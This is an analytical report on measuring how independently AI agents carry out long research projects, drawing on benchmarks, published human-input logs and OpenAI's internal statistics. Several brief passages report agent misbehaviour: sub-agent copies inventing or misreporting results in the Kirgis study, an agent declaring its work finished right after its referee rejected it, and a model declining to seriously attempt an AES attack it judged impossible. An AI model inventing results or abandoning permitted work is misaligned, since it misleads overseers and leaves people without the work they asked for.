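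Someone who needs reliability should not plan around the 27-hour horizon, because it predicts success on only half of tasks that long. With the invented slope of β = 0.6 from the earlier example, a model with that horizon would succeed on 80% of tasks that take about five and a half hours and 99% of tasks that take about eight minutes. The eight-minute figure is only a calculation, since METR does not have enough very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon. If the slope stayed the same and horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, models would take a little over eight months to go from solving half of the 27-hour tasks to solving 80% of them.

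An average success rate of 50% can include large differences between tasks. METR found this with an agent using GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts could therefore help only with the mixed third. Given a program that recognises a correct answer, they might raise the success rate to about two-thirds, but the remaining tasks would need a person's help or a better model.

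### Up to eight days on one problem

METR's tasks end when the agent passes or fails, but other tests let the agent keep improving a score, so they can show where progress stops. The AI company Prime Intellect ran 153 such tests on a variant of the nanoGPT speedrun, the competition from which Zhao and colleagues took their tasks. This variant is scored by training steps instead of minutes. The agent has to improve the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training, so that a small language model reaches a set accuracy in as few steps as possible.

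Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 18 models. Each agent received the training program, a rulebook and eight high-end graphics processors. It had no internet access and was told never to ask for input. It started from a baseline of 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. To claim a new record, the agent had to train the model eight times on fixed random seeds, and the average result had to beat the target by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. The table shows the best result for six of the models and what share of the gap between the baseline and the human record each one closed.

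| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Fewest steps | Gap closed | Agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 saved 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following week. No agent invented a fundamentally new method, and almost all found the same successful ideas, which resemble ones in the published literature. The models differed mainly in how they ran experiments. Training results vary by chance, so a small improvement is easy to miss. Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after one run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice failed to benefit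 from a useful technique because of its own scaling errors.

Stronger models repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the program had changed. Opus 5 set a record by returning to a setting it had already tuned. Kimi K3 removed two techniques behind an earlier record after a later change made them useless. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that were harmful separately but useful together. A supervisor might have told a weaker model to do any of these things, so better experimental habits replaced one kind of human steering.

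Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, picked the best after 24 hours, and continued it if it looked promising. People made this choice without advising the agent, but deciding which line of work deserves another week is part of a research manager's job. The table therefore shows what a model can achieve when someone selects among its attempts, which is better than a typical run would do.

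METR tested agents on the original speedrun, starting close to the human record, and found that they ran out of improvements much sooner. It measured their progress with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget. Two experienced contributors told METR that a 1% speedup takes about 16 hours of work, which METR priced at roughly $2,500. Across six agent runs, each costing more than $10,000, the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but the apparent gains of the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR reran their final programs.

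Running a successful agent twice does not double the gain. METR's explanation is that an agent very cheaply finds the improvements within its ability, and a second copy has the same ability, so it finds none left. People, in this account, work more slowly but can find improvements that agents can't. This would explain why agents do so well on Prime Intellect's version, where a moderately tuned baseline left many known improvements to rediscover, and less well near the frontier. The exact budgets are uncertain because METR based its cost of human work on two interviews and a model's rough estimates, and because it thinks its harness wasted money on experiments.

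Newer models can achieve more. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it performed strongly on a low-budget version of the speedrun. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### How progress slows over a long run

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) can help show whether agents stall in the same way outside a single competition. It tested five models on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Experts had spent an average of 57 hours on each task, and up to 320. Each model made three attempts per task, for 12 hours each, with longer runs on some tasks.

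The agent can test its work as often as it likes with its own tools. It can also submit a version to a separate judge, which runs hidden tests and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. Averaged over all tasks, the best score so far follows an S-shaped curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time worked, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that ceiling, and β sets how steeply it rises. If t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the agent reaches 50% of its ceiling after two hours, 67% after four, 80% after eight and 89% after sixteen, so the last eight hours add only nine percentage points.

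A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the average score over the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point. The average curve is smooth partly because a best score so far can never fall and averaging hides irregularities. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost as well, so the data support a gradual slowdown more clearly than this particular formula. On single tasks, the scores show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and setbacks. A person watching one stalled agent can't use the average curve to tell whether it is about to recover. Restarting it from scratch would also discard useful experience, since agents that continued from their own experience did better than agents that made separate fresh attempts.

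No person advises the agent in *EdgeBench*, but the judge provides some of the guidance a supervisor would. In the professional tasks, the judge simulates several rounds of client comments, and in the mathematics tasks, the agent gets structured guidance while it works. Building this judge took substantial expert effort, and most open-ended research has no equivalent.

That also affects how models learn, because developers using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, need a reliable way to identify success. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may have accelerated less on work that is harder to check.

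### Two research questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this harder kind of work. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not find the answers online. An agent tried to answer each question and write its own paper. Original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

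The Personas paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, examines how the characters that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The second paper covers how to detect when new data differ from the data that models for making predictions from tables, such as TabPFN, can handle. Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the model, additional credit for graphics processors, and full use of a computer and the web. Each could also delegate work to copies of itself, and one copy acted as a referee that saw only the finished paper.

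The agents completed all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset their papers. When four rented machines kept crashing because a system folder was missing, the TabPFN agent found the cause itself. The literature reviews impressed the original authors, who thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. Each agent also produced minor findings that interested the original authors.

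Both papers clearly failed. On a scale from 1 to 6, the Personas paper scored 2 and the TabPFN paper scored 1. The reviewers criticised poorly motivated data and experiments, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and dense writing. NeurIPS would have rejected both without review because they exceeded its nine-page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues list three interventions. They patched a fault in OpenClaw that crashed the agents' sessions, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. The patch was purely logistical. The other two came after the engineering was complete, but they gave the agents slightly more than logistical help with the final papers. By extending the deadline, the team overruled the agents' decision to stop, and its request for a rewrite was an editor's comment. The team had also improved the instructions in advance,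 after two trial runs. For instance, it told the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing unless a copy of the model judged that they had explored enough.

### Why the agents settled for weak results

Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failure first to the agents' poor judgment of when a problem is adequately solved. The agents began with ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, and concluded from the disappointing results that the hypotheses were wrong. The Personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The TabPFN agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours, then spent the rest of the project on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been asked to design could not work.

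Weaker models made a similar mistake in the speedrun when they dropped an idea after one noisy experiment. An agent in the speedrun can easily repeat the experiment and get a clear score, but the TabPFN project had no score that could show the agent had given up too early.

The agents corrected small errors but never abandoned an approach and started again, although they could have had a fresh copy of the model do so. They also managed resources poorly. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own referee had rejected the paper. Over time they lost track of explicit instructions about page limits, exploration and outside reviews.

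The design of the test may explain part of the behaviour. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about the cause. Some see a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became locked into an early belief.

### The agents' reviews and the experts' reviews

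The agents' own referee never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and in its final reviews it identified many of the faults that the experts later criticized.

| Paper | Expert's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The main traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make an unusually easy case |
| Personas | The measure may be circular | A fixed word list may measure the topic instead of the style |
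| Personas | The training data are small and poorly justified | With such harmless training data, the result is almost true by definition |
| TabPFN | A few failed signals do not show that none can work | Six hand-designed statistics do not establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The paper makes no original positive contribution | The result largely confirms what people already believed |

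The experts treated these faults as fatal. The agent's referee listed them among many minor complaints and usually gave a "weak reject", a milder verdict than the experts gave. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

A supervisor in this situation would only need to say which criticism mattered most and insist on new experiments, without having to discover the flaw. That would be a small intervention, though nobody has tested whether these agents would have made good use of it. The comparison also can't show that the AI referee has good judgment, because the referee saw only bad papers. Kirgis and colleagues point out that it might have rejected good ones too.

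### What the collaborators expected

Before sharing any results, the core team asked twelve collaborators to predict how the agents would do. Nine of the eleven who answered the relevant question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve, but the agents overcame every technical obstacle except the OpenClaw fault. Seven of eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick results or manipulate their statistics. The team found no sign of this in the code or logs, and the agents tended to drop attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Copies of the model did invent or misreport results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught each case.

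The collaborators were more accurate about research. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would get at least a "weak accept", and ten of twelve expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. People who assume that an agent will fail at the technical work may therefore monitor the wrong part of the project.

### Objections to the two case studies

Two papers is a very small sample. Both required original empirical work, and agents might do better on questions that need less creativity. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some members of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they openly discuss how this could have influenced the study. These are good reasons to distrust the exact scores, but weaker reasons to doubt the rejections, because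 the papers had faults that the agents' own referee could identify.

One of three manuscripts written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold in peer review at a 2025 workshop. But conference reviewing is inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes, so a single acceptance is weak evidence of how often a system does good research.

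A more serious concern is that the harness may have caused the failure. One reader of *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), which presented the study to a wider audience, objected that budgeting time, keeping track of goals and deciding when work is good enough depend on the harness as well as the model. Two-thirds of the survey's respondents likewise thought that a limited harness might explain a failure. To check this, the team repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness made by the model's developer. The agent improved on the earlier run by using real data that had changed over time, but its experiments were again too small and it made no novel contribution. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending its $3,000 in just over two days. The failure therefore doesn't depend on OpenClaw alone, although an agent might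 still do better in a harness designed for long research projects.

Newer models have since replaced those in the study. On the speedrun, Opus 4.8 closed 39% of the gap to the human record, Opus 5 closed 54%, and Fable 5 closed 82%. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. If agents have improved as quickly at open-ended research as they have on the speedrun, the study is already a poor guide to what the best agents can do.

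AI developers might also make rapid progress without automating open-ended research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this for narrow goals such as efficiency, but doubt it for progress in general. They appeal to Amdahl's law, which says that the slowest part of a process limits its overall speed. If agents did 80% of a project a hundred times faster while people did the remaining 20% at the old speed, the whole project would be only about 4.8 times faster. Even a modest need for human judgment could therefore determine how long research takes.

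### Open-ended tests since the summer

Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that agents are improving at open-ended work but still fall short of skilled people. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful, but they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) included a set of conceptual arguments among the five tasks it used to evaluate Opus 5.5 before its release, so testers now look at judgment as well as optimisation.

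Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its general index of AI capabilities. This makes it unlikely that the agents in the summer study fell short only because their models were old.

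AARRI-Bench is a narrower test of whether agents notice details that human researchers would. The best configuration tested scored 68.3%. Missing such details matters more in a long project, where later work may depend on them.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the verifiable tests are badly misleading about real work. At 80% success, the horizons he estimates from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general capability index and the companies' tasks may include requests that nobody could fulfil. Even if the true ratios were several times smaller, a manager who relied on the benchmark horizons would assign agents much longer tasks than they could reliably complete alone.

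## Logs of human input in single research projects

A few research teams have each published a list of every input they gave an agent during a real project. These logs show what people contribute when they supervise an agent for days or weeks, and sometimes what the agent did next, but they can't measure the effect of the help.

### Pando: 22 inputs in 25.5 hours

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually detailed log. Pando is a benchmark for interpretability methods, which look inside an AI model to explain its behaviour. The team trained 720 small language models to follow hidden rules, such as recommending a car only if its fuel economy is at most 32 miles per gallon. A second AI system sees ten of a model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, then has to predict the model's other decisions. The research agent, Claude Code, had to improve this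 second system. It tried 78 versions and spent about $600.

| Type of input | Number | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up | 6 | Started the session, logged in and configured tools |
| Permission | 1 | Let the agent edit library files as well as its own program |
| Restarts | 4 | Started the research loop, or restarted it when the conversation grew too long |
| Record-keeping | 3 | Told the agent to write down every result |
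| Confirmation | 1 | Confirmed a bug fix that the agent had already made |
| Suggestions | 3 | Encouraged bolder ideas twice and one particular method once |
| Rule clarification | 1 | Said that the agent could not alter the test inputs |
| Code | 3 | Pushed changes to the evaluation program |

The agent made two improvements in its first hour, then spent almost three hours on small changes that achieved nothing. After 21 experiments, Zhong and colleagues told it to "try more radical approaches". In response, it wrote a program that builds simple candidate rules from the ten examples and checks how well each one fits. This was the first version to beat RelP, the best existing tool, on a test of 40 models. Zhong and colleagues consider the instruction their most consequential input, although they had not suggested the idea for the program.

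The researchers may also have contributed to the breakthrough by speeding up evaluation. They noticed that the graphics processors were often idle and rewrote the evaluation program to run five times faster. The agent began using the faster version in experiment 22, the first experiment after the nudge. Faster evaluation makes ambitious ideas quicker to test, though it doesn't supply them, so the log can't show how much of the breakthrough was due to the nudge.

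A similar suggestion later failed to produce another breakthrough. After 49 experiments, the researchers asked for "ground-breaking ideas from first principle", and the agent spent four and a half hours on new sources of information about the models, all of which made the predictions worse. The researchers also encouraged it to try a method called the backward lens, which it had already considered and set aside, and the test confirmed that the agent had been right to do so.

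The rule clarification was also research steering, because it excluded a family of methods. The agent had proposed changing the details of the cars to see how the models' decisions changed, and the researchers told it that the benchmark did not allow this. The permission to edit library files is harder to classify. Zhong and colleagues list it under process management, but it let the agent add RelP to its system five minutes into the run and rewrite an important prompt later.

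The agent's system predicted 82.7% of decisions correctly on the car task, compared with 80.7% for RelP alone. On the other tasks, it predicted 80.6% correctly, compared with 79.2% for RelP alone. These gains are small enough that chance could explain most of them.

### Ten weeks on one image classifier

In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) supervised a much longer project. Their agent had to design an image classifier that compares channels, the separate features a network extracts from a picture, rather than regions of the picture. Most published recipes are for classifiers that compare regions, so the agent couldn't simply copy one. It tested about a hundred changes, one at a time, and kept a change only if it improved on the best version so far.

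The first change raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, from 69.7% to 91.1%, which was about 80% of the agent's total improvement on that dataset. Accuracy plateaued after 13 changes. Only six of the next 29 changes helped, by an average of 0.17 percentage points.

To get past the plateau, the researchers gave the agent access to published papers, allowed it to make deeper changes to the code, and required it to cite a source for each proposal or state that it had none. Accuracy rose from 95.1% to 96.6%. The share of proposals that changed code rose from 5% to 76%, but the share that succeeded rose only from 36% to 38%. The researchers introduced all three measures together, so they can't tell which one mattered.

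The researchers intervened again when the project moved to a larger model and a harder dataset, telling the agent to retune its training settings. The agent had carried its old settings over without checking them, so this advice was useful. Training on blends of pictures, for example, had hurt accuracy on the first dataset but helped on the second. The researchers made two other interventions in this phase. When progress stalled, they told the agent to prioritise structural changes over new settings. When its notes became too long to use effectively, they made it read the whole log at the start of each session and introduced a shorter summary, which the agent wrote.

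The researchers' strongest steering produced only a small gain. Before the last phase, which used the large ImageNet dataset, they demanded bold structural ideas and listed five examples. The agent tried adaptations of all five, but only two of its 18 changes in that phase helped, and accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent recognised that it was stuck and wrote that it should "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another small variation. The researchers ended the project at that point.

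Safdar and Saadeldin describe their table of nine interventions as complete, but they mention other work in their appendix. They wrote scripts to stop the agent from training on a shared login computer and from misreading the job queue. They also spent one to two hours a day during active phases watching for failures and unblocking the agent. If they did this every day for ten weeks, the total would be 70 to 140 hours.

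### One redirection and nine approvals

A single remark can change a project more than a dozen restarts. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Project Management as an Agent Skill*, had an agent develop a fast method for estimating values on a regular map grid. The run lasted 13 hours and 52 minutes and used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a relatively cheap model. The researchers report four steering events:

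1. They wrote the research brief.
2. After a complete first study on synthetic data, they sent the agent back to look for a more significant question and allowed it to install software for reading real climate records.
3. They told it that references did not count towards the page limit.
4. They looked at the draft and asked for missing related work and better figures.

The second event determined the paper's subject. All the paper's main results come from the next six hours, when the agent studied sea-surface temperatures since 1856. The first study had taken nearly eight hours. The agent might eventually have moved on to real data by itself, but in the first study it had strictly avoided installing extra packages.

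The agent handled other setbacks without help. Its own reviewing agents rejected its hypothesis twice, so it went back to the literature, added 15 references and revised the proposal until it passed. The reviewing agents also found two bugs, one of which had made the reported confidence intervals meaningless. The finished method filled gaps in the map well but, contrary to the agent's prediction, did not beat simple forecasting methods at any of the four time ranges tested.

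In MatHarness, people mostly made decisions when the agent asked for them. The agent spent about two weeks studying how molecules on the surface of a copper-zinc catalyst change the position of the zinc atoms. Expert collaborators estimated that the same work would take an experienced PhD researcher one to two months. Fei and colleagues recorded nine approvals and escalations, which varied in importance. In one, a person adopted a uniform calculation setting that the Auditor, the agent that checks the work, had already required. In others, people chose which research proposal to pursue, extended the study to zinc-rich alloys, and accepted 29 of 50 calculations that had stabilized without meeting the strict convergence test.

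The Auditor made the most valuable correction. The draft's central claim was that the shape of the surface reversed the effect of a molecule called formate. The Auditor noticed that the two surfaces being compared also differed in how crowded they were. A person approved the computing time for a fairer comparison, and that comparison refuted the claim. The approval appears in the log as one human input, although the Auditor, which is software, found the problem.

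### Five runs without research advice

Other agents have completed studies with no research advice after the start. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, October 2026) reports five such runs. An agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol had 12 hours to choose its own research question, carry out the study and write a paper, then two more hours to respond to a review. It chose questions about society and the environment, such as whether satellite data can identify year-to-year changes in tree cover.

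Over the five runs, a second AI system sent all 19 messages that the agent received after its instructions. Fourteen were prompts to resume after a usage limit or a temporary outage, and five relayed a review. Fujimura had supplied an access key and opened a terminal, and did nothing else during the runs.

The agent did get substantial help from other models. One criticised its five best candidate questions before the agent chose one, and another reran and reviewed each first draft. The agent accepted all 40 criticisms in the reviews at least in part. In one run, the reviewer noticed that scrambled data produced effects as large as the real data, and the agent withdrew its main claim.

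All five runs produced a finished paper. Two other AI models rated the papers at or near the level of a workshop, a smaller meeting that is easier to get into than a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty. No human experts have evaluated the papers yet, and AI reviewers may be more generous than the people who rejected both papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

### Comparing the five logs

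The table counts inputs made after the start, so it excludes initial briefs and set-up. The research steering column includes some inputs that the researchers labelled differently.

| Project | Task | Duration | Inputs reported | Inputs after the start | Research steering | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Improve a system that predicts models' decisions | 25.5 hours | 22 | 16 | 4 (25%) | Small gain over the best existing tool |
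| Safdar and Saadeldin | Design an image classifier | About 10 weeks | 9 | 8 | 6 (75%) | Large early gain, then long plateaus |
| Chen and colleagues | Develop a method for map data | 13.9 hours | 4 | 3 | 1 (33%) | Working method, failed forecasting claim |
| Fei and colleagues | Study a copper-zinc catalyst | About 2 weeks | 16 | 15 | 3 to 12 (20–80%) | Full manuscript, with main claims checked by experts |
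| Fujimura | Choose and answer a research question, five times | 7 to 18 hours per draft | 19 | 19 | 0 | Five papers near workshop level, according to AI reviewers |

The range for the catalyst project depends on how many of the nine approvals were real choices, which the log does not record.

The totals also count very different things. Zhong and colleagues intervened about once every hour and a half after set-up, while Safdar and Saadeldin did so about once every nine days. This difference is a poor measure of how independent the agents were, partly because about 90% of the second agent's ten weeks went on queueing and training. The interventions also varied in size. A single one by Safdar and Saadeldin could be a rewritten brief with a new rule, a compulsory self-assessment and five research ideas, while one by Zhong and colleagues could be as small as confirming a bug fix. The steering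 column is a slightly better guide to how much scientific help each agent received.

### How the initial brief hides human work

Fujimura's count of zero pieces of research advice depends on very thorough preparation. The main instructions are about 7,300 words long. A separate guide of about 2,400 words instructs the agent to find a question by listing recent technologies, working out what each makes possible, looking for people in other fields who could use it, writing at least twelve candidates, and putting each through six checks. These include rejecting questions whose answers follow from definitions and questions that nobody can test against public data. An experienced supervisor might give a student the same advice halfway through a project.

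Fujimura wrote these instructions over 13 development runs, revising them after each run to fix the problems it had revealed. A correction made during a run would count as an intervention, but the same correction is not counted if it is added to the instructions before the next run. The corrections that Fei and colleagues stored in their harness also go uncounted in later runs. This is a sensible way to build a system, but a low count in a late run partly reflects help given in earlier ones.

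The development runs suggest that the brief strongly influenced the research. In the first run, the agent received no field or procedure for choosing a question. It thought of two candidate questions, picked a classical probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. In later runs, the instructions set the field to computer science, and the agents mostly chose topics such as data caches and document retrieval. Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting societal problems to study with open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidate questions were about societal problems, compared with none in the two runs before, and the agent studied pollutants in drinking water.

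Fujimura changed other instructions at the same time, so the sentence may not explain the whole result. Still, whoever wrote it probably had more influence on the subject of the research than any of the people who sent nudges to the Pando agent. Fujimura concludes that a human still chooses the research area, but that the choice becomes small and explicit.

People can contribute a lot beforehand even when the brief is short. The MatHarness objective was a single sentence, but the agent also had instructions from human experts on building surfaces, testing convergence and diagnosing failed simulations. Zhong and colleagues gave their agent a starting system that combined two methods they already knew worked well. A useful log would therefore include the brief, any expert instructions that came with it and the revision history of those instructions.

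### Encouragement in cryptography and mathematics

Some of the most impressive results have much less detailed records. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, then a candidate for a US digital signature standard. One researcher worked with Claude Mythos Preview, which needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to find, develop and verify the attack. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in the relevant branch of cryptography. The human input was project management, such as advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software for checking calculations. Anthropic doesn't report the number of messages, so we know what kind of help was sufficient but can't tell how much of it the model received.

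A second attack, on a weakened version of the AES cipher, is better documented. At first the model declined to make a serious attempt because it believed that improving on existing attacks was impossible. The researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need a lot of prompting, and it rewrote its harness to search for new ideas. After the model made some progress, the researcher asked it to attack a harder version. Over the next three days the researcher sent it three substantive messages, first telling it to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, then refusing its request to switch to a different cipher, and finally reminding it that "low hanging fruit" was not enough.

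Anthropic says the model made this discovery almost entirely autonomously. The model did supply the technical ideas, but the researcher chose a harder target, kept the model from abandoning it and insisted on a publishable result. Those messages were research steering, not just encouragement, because they concerned the goal. Similar messages might also have stopped the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study from settling for weak results.

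A person can give this kind of help without understanding the subject. Anthropic also describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner, whose messages were mostly variants of "keep going", told it to try again. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound in the same area of mathematics.

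Persistence takes a lot of computing time, however, and doesn't always improve the results. In the Pando run, the request for ground-breaking ideas led to four and a half hours of work and no improvement. A person who says "keep going" is judging that another day of computing is worthwhile, and such decisions are more likely to be retold when they succeed.

Two results in theoretical computer science from October 2026 needed even less help during the discovery. In *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, a central logic problem, with no human input. Another internal Anthropic model produced a proof of faster algorithms for two other standard problems, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof for *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly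 Subcubic APSP*. A count of interventions during the search would leave out their work because it came after the model had a proof.

### Missing failures and self-classified inputs

Published logs probably make agents look more independent than they usually are, because a team whose agent needs constant help may abandon the project and not publish its log. Anthropic says its two main cryptographic attacks were the strongest it had found, but its announcement doesn't include the number of searches that found nothing. Chen and colleagues mention another run, which stopped when its proposed method turned out to be slower than the existing one, but they don't list the human inputs to that run.

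Fujimura took the most care to avoid this problem. The preregistered plan required reporting every run, including failures. But Fujimura departed from the plan by counting a pilot run after seeing the results of three later runs, and disclosed this.

Researchers also classify their own inputs, and some of their labels understate how much people helped. Zhong and colleagues write in their main text that people gave no guidance on specific methods, but their appendix includes the suggestion to try the backward lens. Chen and colleagues count four steering events, but people also prompted another model to reformat the paper and check its citations, and ordered a separate check for invented content. In the MatHarness project, a damaged file once made a calculation restart endlessly. In the main text, the researchers credit the system with finding the cause, but in an appendix they call it a "human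 diagnosis", and the repair is listed in the log as a human correction.

These inconsistencies are visible only because the researchers published so much detail. Someone outside the team could reduce the problem by classifying the original messages without knowing how the project turned out.

Even a complete and fairly labelled log would not show which inputs were necessary. Zhong and colleagues could have tested whether the Pando agent needed the nudge towards radical approaches by restarting it several times from experiment 21, with and without the message. The entire run cost about $600, so the experiment would be affordable for a project of that size.

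## OpenAI's records of research tasks given to agents

Teams that publish logs of single projects choose which projects to write about, but a company can examine the everyday work of its whole research staff, including the failures. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models and the coding agent Codex, published two such studies in 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (6 September) and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November). The studies are good evidence that people still help with much of the longer work, but weaker evidence of how quickly agents are becoming independent.

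### How an AI classifier judges a session

A researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run has slowed down, then exchange several messages with it while it works. Another AI agent, which OpenAI calls an "agentic classifier", reads the session and estimates how long the task would have taken a person. It also judges whether the agent succeeded and notes whether the researcher intervened. OpenAI then groups the tasks by estimated human time and calculates results for each group.

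The September chart of success rates omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, so a few enthusiasts can't determine the result. All the September charts also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could matter more. If 30 tasks out of 100 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are unclear, the chart would show a success rate of 50%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The unclear cases probably include much of the open-ended work, because it is easier to establish that a program runs than that an analysis is sound.

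OpenAI uses "researcher" for anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Many of the tasks may therefore be engineering or support work, and a success rate for "research tasks" is weaker evidence of how well agents design experiments than the name suggests.

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, whereas before June their total runtime had been lower than people's. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the November report put the average at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. Runtime measures only activity, since an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach adds a full workday to the total. The August figure therefore doesn't mean that every researcher had gained three colleagues, though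 Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound that way.

### Help with over half of the longer successes

In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July, but that agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on more complex tasks. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had involved at least one intervention.

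This figure is the share of successful tasks that had human help, so it leaves out any failed tasks that people tried to rescue. A task with one correction also counts the same as a task with thirty.

Longer tasks also give people more opportunities to step in. If each hour's worth of human work carried a 12% chance of an intervention, independently of the other hours, people would intervene in 12% of one-hour tasks, 32% of three-hour tasks, and 54% of six-hour tasks (1 − 0.88⁶ ≈ 0.54). Most long tasks can therefore involve an intervention even if most of the work within them goes smoothly, and some of the extra steering on complex tasks may simply reflect their length.

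### Unassisted success from March to October

The November report instead estimated the share of all tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the following figures.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

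Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention doubled for two-to-four-hour tasks and rose by a factor of 2.7 for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The October share for the longer tasks was higher than the March share for the shorter ones. Even so, almost two-thirds of the longer tasks in October either failed or involved a person.

In September's report, fewer than half of the successes on longer tasks had no help. If the other report's unassisted success rate of 35% applies to the same tasks, agents succeeded at more than 70% of them overall.

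That calculation isn't valid, because the September share covers six months, mostly in the spring and summer, while the 35% covers October. If people had almost stopped helping by October, the overall rate could be barely above 35%. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so it may have defined a success or an intervention differently in the two reports. For the same reasons, we can't tell from the November figures whether the share of successes with help has fallen since September.

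### Monitoring a training run and writing serving code

How often agents succeed without human help depends greatly on the type of work. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI estimated the unassisted success rate between 1 August and 18 October at 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a trained model and delivers its answers to users.

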